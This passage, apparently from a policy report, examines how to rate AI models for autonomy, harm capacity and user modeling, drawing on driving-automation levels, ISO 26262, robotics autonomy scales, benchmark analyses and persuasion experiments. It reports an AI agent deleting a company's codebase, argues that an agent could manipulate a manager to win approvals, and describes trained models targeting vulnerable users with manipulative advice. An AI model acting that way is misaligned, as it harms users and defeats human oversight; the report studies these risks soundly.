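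They will also have to explain what a high user-modeling score should lead to, because the same ability can protect people. Bengio and colleagues want services to monitor conversations for users who may be vulnerable, so that someone can step in. That requires modeling users. A rule that simply limited user modeling could stop a chatbot from noticing that a user was in despair.

### Ratings without a threat

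A company can't tell from an autonomy score which harms to prepare for. A new model that scores 4 out of 5 might delete a customer's files, help run a fraud, or process invoices for years without incident, so the company still wouldn't know whether to hire a virologist, a network engineer or an accountant. A threshold for cyberattacks would at least help it identify the likely attackers. Zheng and colleagues make a similar complaint about the user-role levels, which they say leave out consequences.

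Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a partial answer, because their proposal leaves room for threat analysis. They see value in regulating systems by level of risk or by the industry that uses them, and they offer profiles as a way to do both better. In their scheme, an autonomy score indicates how closely people need to watch a system, and other analysis can establish what to watch for.

Some safeguards also work without a detailed account of the threat. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. A rule that a person must approve any irreversible action could have stopped the agent whether it was confused, misaligned or under a hacker's control. An autonomy rating is a reasonable basis for such a rule, because the more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to notice that something is wrong.

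Feng and colleagues suggest using autonomy levels to guide testing. Evaluators should closely examine how an agent at level 4 or 5 makes long plans, and check that one at level 2 or 3 asks for help when it needs to. The levels don't identify a threat either, but they help a company decide where to spend its testing budget.

These answers are fairly convincing for autonomy, where logs, approvals and off-switches help against many different dangers. They are less convincing for harm capacity. A score of 5 would justify extra care, such as better protection against theft, but the company would still need to know whether the harm was biological or digital to block the right requests. Adding that information would more or less turn the score into a threshold for each kind of harm. For user modeling, a company might limit how long a system remembers personal details without knowing who would misuse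 them, but none of these authors makes that argument.

Who can do the rating depends on who controls an agent's tools and permissions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regular reassessment for each deployment, and Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate whenever an agent's tools changed. ExxonMobil can do both because it decides what its own agents may access. A frontier developer that sells access to a model usually can't, because its customers choose most of the tools and permissions. It does control these for the agents that work inside its own company, so its frontier safety policy could start by rating those.

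## What autonomy levels in driving and robotics show

A carmaker decides which roads its driving system may use and when the person in the driver's seat has to take over, so, like ExxonMobil with its own agents, it can rate autonomy knowing how people will use the system. Engineers were rating autonomy long before AI companies existed, and the best-known early scale, for undersea robots, dates from 1978. They now mostly use autonomy levels to specify who is responsible for what, and other methods to judge danger.

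### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

The best-known levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body that first published them in 2014 under the number J3016. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) splits driving into jobs and sets the level by whether the person or the system does each one. One job is controlling the car's motion by steering, braking and accelerating. Another is watching the road and responding to what happens. The last, which SAE calls the "fallback", is taking over when the system fails or meets conditions it can't handle.

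| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited conditions |
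| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1, because the driver still steers. Adding automatic lane-keeping makes it level 2, but the driver still has to watch the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching, but has to respond if the system signals for help or something obvious goes wrong, such as a tire blowing out. At level 4 the system can pull over and stop if nobody responds, so the person in the driver's seat could be asleep.

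SAE assigns levels to features, not to whole cars. One car might have level 1 cruise control, a level 2 highway assistant, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature that parks it. The driver's duties then change several times in one trip.

The last column of the table concerns the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers designed a feature to work, which can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle drives itself only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. SAE acknowledges that who drives and where are separate matters, and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. To describe a feature accurately, an engineer has to give both its level and its domain.

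### Why a higher level is not a better or more dangerous car

Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades. A level 3 car that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far better technology than they do, despite its lower number. SAE therefore calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name the levels without ranking them. It also rejects fractions such as "level 2.5", because a given job belongs either to the system or to a person.

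The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level based on what it designed the feature to do, not on test results. SAE considers it impossible in practice to specify a set of tests that would determine the level. A prototype designed for level 4 is at level 4 even while a test driver supervises every trip. If someone falls asleep while using a level 3 feature, SAE still classifies them as the person who is ready to take over.

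This makes sense for a list of duties, because drivers couldn't know what they are supposed to do if the level changed every time someone neglected a duty. But it also means that the level describes how a trip should go, not how often trips go wrong. The levels do imply some minimum abilities, since a level 4 feature must be able to bring the car to a safe stop. SAE warns, however, against calling a feature "unsafe" because it is level 3 rather than level 4.

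The levels also leave out how much damage a vehicle could do. A delivery cart that crosses a campus at walking pace and a 40-ton truck on a highway can both be at level 4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who based their autonomy scale for AI agents on these levels, dealt with this by scoring efficacy separately.

### How people misread the levels

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent more than three years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. In their joint report of January 2022, they wrote that people disagreed considerably about what each SAE level covered, "even among those working in the field". One reason was that people often relied on SAE's summary tables and didn't read the other 40 or so pages.

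A driverless taxi that never leaves its city can finish a trip without human help at level 4, though a common mistake was to think that only a level 5 car could. The Commissions used "self-driving" much more broadly, to include cars that drive themselves only on motorways. Autovista24's *Legal changes needed for autonomous vehicles in England, Scotland and Wales*, a trade press article about the Commissions' proposals, equated the term with level 5.

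Level 3 has proved the most difficult level of driving automation. It lets a person stop paying attention to the road but relies on them to take over when the car signals, and a late response could cause a crash. At level 4, a late response is only inconvenient because the car will stop safely anyway.

The words "autonomous" and "self-driving" have added to the confusion. SAE advises against both because people apply them to everything from level 1 upward. It also points out that even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands and so do not govern themselves. The Commissions had another reason to keep "autonomous" out of the law, namely that a car with an empty driver's seat may still depend on staff in a remote control center. In *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* (2021), SAE International called its own classification "perpetually controversial".

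An AI company that published a single autonomy level for a model could run into similar trouble. Some readers would take a high level as a warning, others would take it as a selling point, and few would look up the company's definition.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The Commissions decided not to tie their proposals to an SAE level. The levels depend on what a manufacturer intends, but someone must check that a car can drive itself without relying on a driver before the law stops holding drivers responsible. Parliament followed this approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

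Under the Act, the government has to decide whether a feature can drive safely and legally, in specified places and circumstances, without anyone monitoring it. If so, it can authorize the feature, and a named company becomes responsible for how the car drives. If the feature needs a person to drive for part of the trip, that person has a new legal role, "user-in-charge", while the feature is on and they are in the vehicle, in a position to control it but not doing so.

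Suppose a woman turns on a self-driving feature authorized for motorways, and the car then speeds through roadworks. She has not committed an offense, because she is the "user-in-charge" and is not liable for the way the car drives. Near her exit, the car signals her to take over within a limited time. If she doesn't, she loses this immunity when the time runs out. She would also lose it if she had tampered with the car to make the feature work on roads where it was not authorized.

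According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), her other duties throughout the trip include being fit to drive, staying awake and in the driver's seat, keeping off her phone, and making sure that the car is insured and any children are wearing seat belts. If a vehicle can complete whole trips with nobody in this role, a licensed operator has to oversee it.

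A person using the same technology can therefore have different duties depending on whether the government has authorized it. In December 2021, Mercedes became the first company to get approval for a lane-keeping system under a new United Nations regulation. Britain recognizes approvals under that regulation, but the Commissions explained that under their scheme a driver could not lawfully use such a system as self-driving until Britain had separately authorized the vehicle.

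The Act also restricts marketing. A driver who wrongly believes that a car can drive itself may stop watching the road, so the Act makes it an offense for businesses to advertise driver assistance in a way that could cause this confusion. Some terms will be reserved for authorized vehicles. The Commissions wanted "self-driving" to be one of them. SAE discourages people from using the phrase, but the Commissions preferred to give it a legal meaning.

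There is little evidence yet on whether this works better than levels. The government can't authorize any vehicle until it has a statement of safety principles in force, and it only published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June 2026. According to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, an article by the law firm CMS, the draft has ten principles and the consultation closed on September 9. The principles have to aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

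The Act suggests a different way to use an autonomy rating. Toh and Jain would rate a system's autonomy first and apply stricter rules if it was high. In Britain, a carmaker has to provide safety evidence first, and permission for the car to drive without supervision depends on that evidence.

### How carmakers rate danger

Carmakers rate danger with a separate standard, ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2011. It covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and the situations in which that would matter, then give each combination three ratings:

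- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that a person may well not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E1 to E4 and rates how often a car is in the situation. E4 covers situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time.
- **Controllability** is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

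A table in the standard converts the three ratings into a class from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous design and testing. Adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose the electric motor that assists the steering could suddenly turn the wheels while the car is on a highway. The crash could kill someone (S3), cars spend a lot of time on highways (E4), and few drivers could correct the steering in time (C3). The total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the hazard is in class D. Now suppose the motor is so weak that nearly every driver could hold the wheel straight (C1). A crash would be just as deadly and cars would spend just as long on highways, but the total falls to 8, which is class B.

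Autonomy affects the class through controllability. An attentive driver with hands on the wheel might easily correct a small steering error, but a passenger asleep in a level 4 car could not. If the carmaker removes the driver's role without replacing it, the same malfunction could go from C1 to C3 in controllability, and from class B to class D.

This is a more careful version of Toh and Jain's idea that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a malfunction, because autonomy raises the rating only where a person could have prevented the harm. ISO 26262 also has an S0 rating for malfunctions that injure nobody, and these need no class even if nobody can control them. An agent that ordered too many nails for a hardware store would be similar. Even an S3 rating does not determine the class by itself, since a deadly malfunction in a very rare situation (E1) that almost any driver could handle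 (C1) totals only 5.

Engineers must also make these ratings without counting any safety mechanisms they plan to add, so a safeguard can't lower the rating that made it necessary.

ISO 26262 keeps the ratings separate during the analysis and merges them at the end, which loses some information. Suppose a malfunction matters in everyday driving and few drivers could control it, but it causes only light injuries (S1, E4, C3). Its ratings also total 8, so it is in class B, like the deadly steering fault that nearly every driver could correct.

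Carmakers can accept merging three ratings into one class because the class mainly determines how rigorously they develop the part, and they keep the original ratings on file. A merged class would be less useful to an AI company, which has to choose between quite different kinds of safeguard.

### Rating autonomy in robotics

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people could share control of underwater robots with computers. It included a scale of ten levels, which later authors usually give in roughly this form:

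1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
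10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

If the person doesn't respond, the computer waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told about the computer's actions. The scale therefore combines control over an action with knowledge of it, although a company might need different safeguards for each.

The scale also covers only choosing and carrying out an action, which is a small part of what many machines do. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens rated four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One of their examples, an American missile defense system, was highly automated in the first three functions, but a person controlled the firing of the interceptor. Any single level would be misleading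 for such a system.

Their profile alone did not determine how much to automate. Designers also had to consider how automation would affect the people involved, such as whether they would become complacent, lose track of events or forget how to do the job. Then they had to consider how reliable the system was and how serious an error would be. The three authors rated autonomy in detail, then used the likely harm to limit it. For air traffic control, they recommended highly automated decisions only where the risk was low. Elsewhere, the computer could suggest a course of action but should not carry it out.

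From 2003, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed another scheme, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. It scores a robot on how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is. A robot vacuum cleaner may run for weeks without help, but its mission is simple and its environment is easy. A rescue robot searching a collapsed building for survivors may need help every few minutes and still be the more impressive machine.

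ALFUS can also combine its scores into one level from 0 to 10. This brings back the problem of a single number, because a high score for independence can offset a low score for mission difficulty. ALFUS does not score harm, so an armed robot and one with only a camera could get the same scores if they patrolled the same streets with equally little help.

In 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning autonomy levels. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, said that competing definitions had confused developers, buyers and commanders, and that the department had wasted time and money trying to reconcile them. It also said that people took a level to mean that a machine had one fixed amount of autonomy, when the amount can differ between functions and change during a mission. Above all, the report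 objected that the levels drew attention to the computer, while success depended on how the computer and its operators worked together.

A surveillance drone, for example, might take off and hold its course by itself while one person aims its camera and another interprets the pictures. If the radio link fails, the drone might have to fly home without help. The Board wanted designers to ask how they had divided the decisions among people and machines, how that division would change over the mission, and what they would gain or lose by dividing them differently.

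SAE published its levels less than two years later, and people around the world now use them. The Board could still be right, because SAE had a narrower problem. SAE was classifying one task, driving, and it assigned each level to a single feature under stated conditions. The Board was considering systems ranging from drones to ships, where one number has to cover many tasks. General-purpose AI also performs many tasks, so it is much more like the Board's problem than SAE's.

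### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Writing down who does which job carries over fairly easily to AI agents, and Feng and colleagues have already done something similar with their user roles. Driving rules also emphasize the handover from system to person. An agent that works on a company's database for six hours and then asks for help may leave its user with hundreds of changes to read before she can make a sensible decision. In SAE's description of level 3, the system asks for help early enough for a person to respond, and under the British Act the user-in-charge keeps her immunity until the time for taking over has run out. A company could set similar conditions for its agents, such as saving their work in a state that people can undo and waiting as long as the user needs.

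The operational design domain is harder to carry over, because a general-purpose model doesn't have one. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it, with frontier safety policies, which mostly assess what a model can do regardless of setting. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot, which needs different precautions in a care home, where it may touch frail people, than in a factory, where the people most at risk may be those who repair it.

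McDermid and colleagues apply this reasoning to the autonomy threshold Google had in 2024. They think autonomy could be a common cause of many harms, but could also be harmless in a system that makes pictures of cats, or useful in one that looks for signs of cancer. In traditional safety engineering, nobody could tell whether autonomy was harmful without knowing the application. This is a strong reason to rate the autonomy granted in each deployment, but a weak reason to give every model an autonomy score that triggers safeguards.

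Under ISO 26262, car engineers can assess a part before they know where it will go, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A carmaker might put a motor at every wheel, combine one on the rear axle with one at each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. Analyzing all the possibilities was more complicated than analyzing an actual design, and a frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

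But some dangers do not depend on the intended use. McDermid and colleagues compare the theft of a model's weights to an aircraft engine bursting and cutting power, fuel and hydraulic lines at once. Engineers study these bursts separately because their effects can spread so far. A developer likewise needs to know what a stolen model could do, whatever customers use the model for.

ISO 26262's three ratings could work well for accidents with AI agents. For an agent that might delete a company's records, severity would be how much harm the loss would do, exposure would be how often the agent has access to the records, and controllability would be whether someone could stop the deletion or restore a backup. The company could estimate all three from its own operations.

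The method works much less well for the catastrophes that frontier safety policies cover. A car has a fixed task, and engineers know what its worst accidents look like. They can estimate exposure from how people drive and controllability from tests with drivers. No comparable records exist for a pandemic started with a chatbot's help. The severity scale is also too short. Its top level, S3, covers both a crash that kills one person and a crash that kills forty, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. ISO 26262 is also about malfunctions, whereas a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon is working as its user intended.

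Neither driving nor robotics has a rating for user modeling. The closest concern in both fields is that people trust machines too much. SAE describes systems that monitor whether drivers are paying attention and considers them useful mainly at levels 2 and 3, and Parasuraman and colleagues worried about complacency. But in those cases people misjudge the machine because of advertising or habit, not because the machine is studying them to find out what will persuade them.

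The older scales could ignore user modeling because they treated the person as an independent check. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts only if the person approves, and a steering system cannot persuade its driver to approve. An AI agent often writes the explanation the person relies on to decide. If it can tell that a manager is tired, trusts confident summaries and dislikes reading logs, it may get approval for almost anything. The agent would still be rated level 5, but the manager would have little more control than at level 7, where the computer acts first and informs people afterward.

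## Whether the three properties rise together

If user modeling can undo a safeguard that an autonomy rating assumes, a company has a reason to score it separately. But if every model that could work alone for longer also understood people better and could do more damage, the company would learn nearly as much from one score as from three.

Models' scores on ordinary tests mostly rise together. The evidence on persuasion and user modeling is more mixed, and how much autonomy a model is given depends on people's choices as well as on the model.

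### How Epoch turns many tests into one number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have been tested on all of them, and a plain average would give an unfairly low score to a model tested only on the hard ones. Epoch therefore uses a method from school testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams, which uses the marks of pupils who took both exams to help work out which was harder.

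Epoch estimates a capability, C, for each model, and a difficulty, D, and slope, α, for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines them in this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model at 140 on the index should get 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should get 72% and 59%. Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the real scores, then fixes the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

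The formula has only one C for each model, so it assumes that a single ability underlies all the scores. A model that was very good at coding and very bad at puzzles would get a middling C, and Epoch's predictions for both kinds of test would be wrong. Epoch finds that its predictions match the real scores very well, though it still publishes separate indexes for software engineering and math.

### How much one number explains

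Researchers can measure how well one number summarizes models' benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. With five benchmarks, that sum would capture 100% of the variation if the scores were perfectly correlated and about 20% if they were unrelated.

Ren, Basart and colleagues did this with 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024) because they suspected that many safety benchmarks really measured general ability. Krakauer, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and Zhu, in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), have since analyzed newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* report similar analyses.

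| Analysis | Data | Variation that one component or factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models, 12 benchmarks | 71% |
| Epoch AI | Up to 39 benchmarks, with estimates for missing scores | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 versions and settings of models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |

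Krakauer notes that one component typically explains only 40% to 60% of the variation in human intelligence test scores. So AI models differ mainly in overall ability, more so than people do.

Even so, two benchmarks can rank many models differently. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. At that correlation, if scores are roughly bell-shaped, two benchmarks would put a random pair of models in opposite orders about 23% of the time.

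Much of the agreement comes from progress over time. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, because feet and reading both improve with age. Likewise, a 2025 model beats a 2020 model at almost everything. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark, the share of the variation that one component explained fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment in Zhu's slightly different analysis lowered the share from 75% to 60%, although with so few models the true drop could be zero. A rating profile is most useful for telling apart models of about the same age, and among those models the common factor probably explains less of the variation than the unadjusted figures.

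Krakauer also thinks models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also supports the claim by showing that most of the correlations between benchmarks turn negative once he removes the common component. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the common component is close to a plain average of the five scores, and whatever remains after subtracting an average must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five unrelated scores, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The positive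 correlations that remained are more informative. Competition math still correlated with graduate-level science, and grade-school arithmetic with coding.

Epoch's analysis is more relevant to autonomy. Its second component, which had borderline statistical significance, was higher for models that were good at operating a computer and doing office work over many steps, and lower for models that were good at understanding video and solving very hard math problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Skill at long, independent tasks therefore seems to vary somewhat between companies even when general ability is similar.

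Zhu tested the same idea by hiding each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work in turn and predicting models' scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead of one average raised that to 81%, though the advantage reversed with a different family of prediction methods. A company that knew only models' general scores could therefore predict most of the variation in their scores on these four benchmarks.

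Epoch offers two explanations for why one number summarizes models' scores so well. There may be a single deep ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be largely unrelated, and developers raise them all because customers want them all. Past scores would look much the same under either explanation, but future scores might not. If the second is right, a company could build a model that was superb at network engineering but mediocre at reading people, by leaving out the training for it. Epoch leans slightly toward the second explanation, partly because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced math.

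Harm capacity is probably strongly linked to general ability where the danger depends on knowledge. Ren and colleagues found that the risk of models helping to make weapons rose with their general capabilities. This is plausible because a model that answers questions about viruses better usually answers questions on other subjects better too. But harm capacity also depends on tools and access, so a mediocre model connected to a power grid could have more of it than a brilliant one confined to a chat window.

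### What makes a model persuasive

The benchmarks in Krakauer's and Zhu's analyses cover subjects like math, science, coding and office work. They don't test persuasion, so their agreement can't show whether persuasion follows the same trend.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on this, which the journal *Science* later published. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to bring them round to a given position. Each person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a conversation lasted about nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved people about 9 points toward the model's side, compared with a control group. Some changes to the model or its instructions made much more difference than others:

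| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o of the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive when they all had the same post-training. Among commercial models, whose post-training varied, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, shifted them by 10.5.

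The draft-picking result is even harder to explain by a single underlying ability. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose among its draft replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The small model had not changed and was no better at chemistry or coding. A developer who had rated its persuasiveness from its general ability would have missed this increase of about half.

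Persuasiveness came mostly from making many checkable claims in the conversation. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, some participants talked with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and others watched a short video of a human campaigner arguing for it. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 raised it by 22, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 21, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 by 19 each. Across both experiments, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, Claude models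 were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

This ranking doesn't follow general ability very closely. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. Instructions also affected models differently. Telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information made it noticeably less persuasive, although the same instruction had been the most effective in the British study.

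But Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that general progress is making models more persuasive. Claude 3.5 did about as well as campaign advertising in an earlier study with a similar design, while all the models in the new study did better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics, which also found that general capability correlated strongly with success at persuasion. The results are compatible if persuasiveness rises with general ability from one generation to the next but depends heavily on later training within a generation. A company could then use a general score to see that its next model will probably be more persuasive, but the score would be a poor guide to which of two current models is more persuasive.

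### What personal facts add

Personal information had the smallest effect in the British study, about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation. In a well-known experiment published the same year, personal information seemed to matter much more.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts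 than without them.

Salvi and colleagues first reported that the facts had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. GPT-4's odds were still 49% higher with the facts (1.81 / 1.22 ≈ 1.49), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

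The studies therefore conflict less than they seemed to. The British study had a huge sample and could detect an effect of less than half a point, while the debate experiment was too small to distinguish a modest effect from none. Their designs may also explain some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could not win by presenting a large number of facts. When a debater can make only a few arguments, choosing ones that suit the listener may matter more.

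Newer work suggests the quality of the information matters too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalized messages did better in one of its experiments, while messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting results and notes an argument that tailoring messages to personality traits or moral values should work better than tailoring them to demographics. A model learns much less about a man from the fact that he is 54 and votes conservative than from the fact that he has just lost his job and is ashamed to tell his wife.

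None of these experiments removes user modeling completely, because even a model given no personal information can learn about someone from what they write during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and part of this advantage may come from answering each person's doubts. The experiments also concern politics, debates and charity, and a swindler may gain far more from knowing a victim's fears than a campaigner does from knowing a voter's age.

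Still, the evidence is good enough to justify rating persuasion and user modeling separately. A model can persuade many people with almost no information about them. If a company combined the two in one rating, it might respond to a high score by limiting the personal data its model stores, which would barely reduce political persuasion. A low persuasion score could also hide strong user modeling, since a model might make very accurate inferences about its users without attempting to change their views.

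### A model's picture of its user

Researchers can sometimes detect how a model represents its user from the model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues recorded this activity during conversations with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that has 13 billion weights. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to work out the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the recordings.

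The researchers could also change the model's answers by altering its internal representation of the user. The model's first answer to a question about travel from Boston to Honolulu included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its internal activity toward a user of low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights. A user would have had no sign that this answer depended on an estimate of their socioeconomic status.

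Llama 2 was not a strong model, and even its much larger version, with 70 billion weights, was the weakest of the 19 that Krakauer ranked. Models can therefore develop at least a rough form of user modeling well below the level of general ability that frontier safety policies are meant to address. Stronger models probably model users better, since they make better inferences of most kinds. But no study comparable to the benchmark studies seems to have measured how closely user modeling follows general ability.

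Training can also change how a model uses what it infers about a user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models to get positive feedback from simulated users, a minority of whom would reward manipulative or harmful answers. Even when as few as 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and give them such answers, while behaving properly with everyone else. In one conversation, a model playing a therapist told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

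An evaluator who tested such a model on a hundred ordinary users might see nothing wrong. The training rewarded approval and was not meant to teach math, science or coding, so a general score would probably not have revealed the change either. The users were simulated, and real people may be harder for a model to tell apart. But the experiment shows that a model's treatment of vulnerable people can get much worse while its other abilities stay roughly the same.

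User modeling can also affect people without persuading them of anything. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The model remembered earlier conversations with one group, had a summary of a long questionnaire about each person in the second group, and had no personal information about the third. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. But personalization did affect what people shared about themselves and how they responded to advice, and the effects of memory differed from those of the questionnaire summary.

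This result makes it somewhat less likely that memory alone would make people attached to a chatbot. However, if a model's knowledge of its users changes what they tell it, a test of persuasion would miss an effect that matters for privacy.

### How much freedom people give an agent

Granted autonomy can differ from ability in principle, as Feng and colleagues argue, and data from Anthropic show that it does in practice.

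In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. The median stretch of work between one human message and the next lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose fairly smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with more.

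New users let Claude Code carry out every step without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Since both groups had access to the same models, the autonomy users granted could double without any change in the agent's capabilities. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. Many seem to have switched from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in, which may be better or worse oversight depending on whether they can undo a mistake in time.

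Agents may also be able to do more alone than people let them. As Chen and colleagues note, METR estimated in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a professional almost five hours, succeeding about half the time. The comparison with Anthropic's 45 minutes is rough, because METR measures how long a person would need, while Anthropic measures how long the agent works. An agent might do five hours of human work in less than an hour. People also have good reason not to hand over a job that an agent will fail at half the time.

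A single general score might therefore be a reasonable proxy for the ability to work alone, apart from differences like "Claudiness". It can't measure granted autonomy, because two customers can give the same model very different permissions.

### Equal ability, unequal cheating

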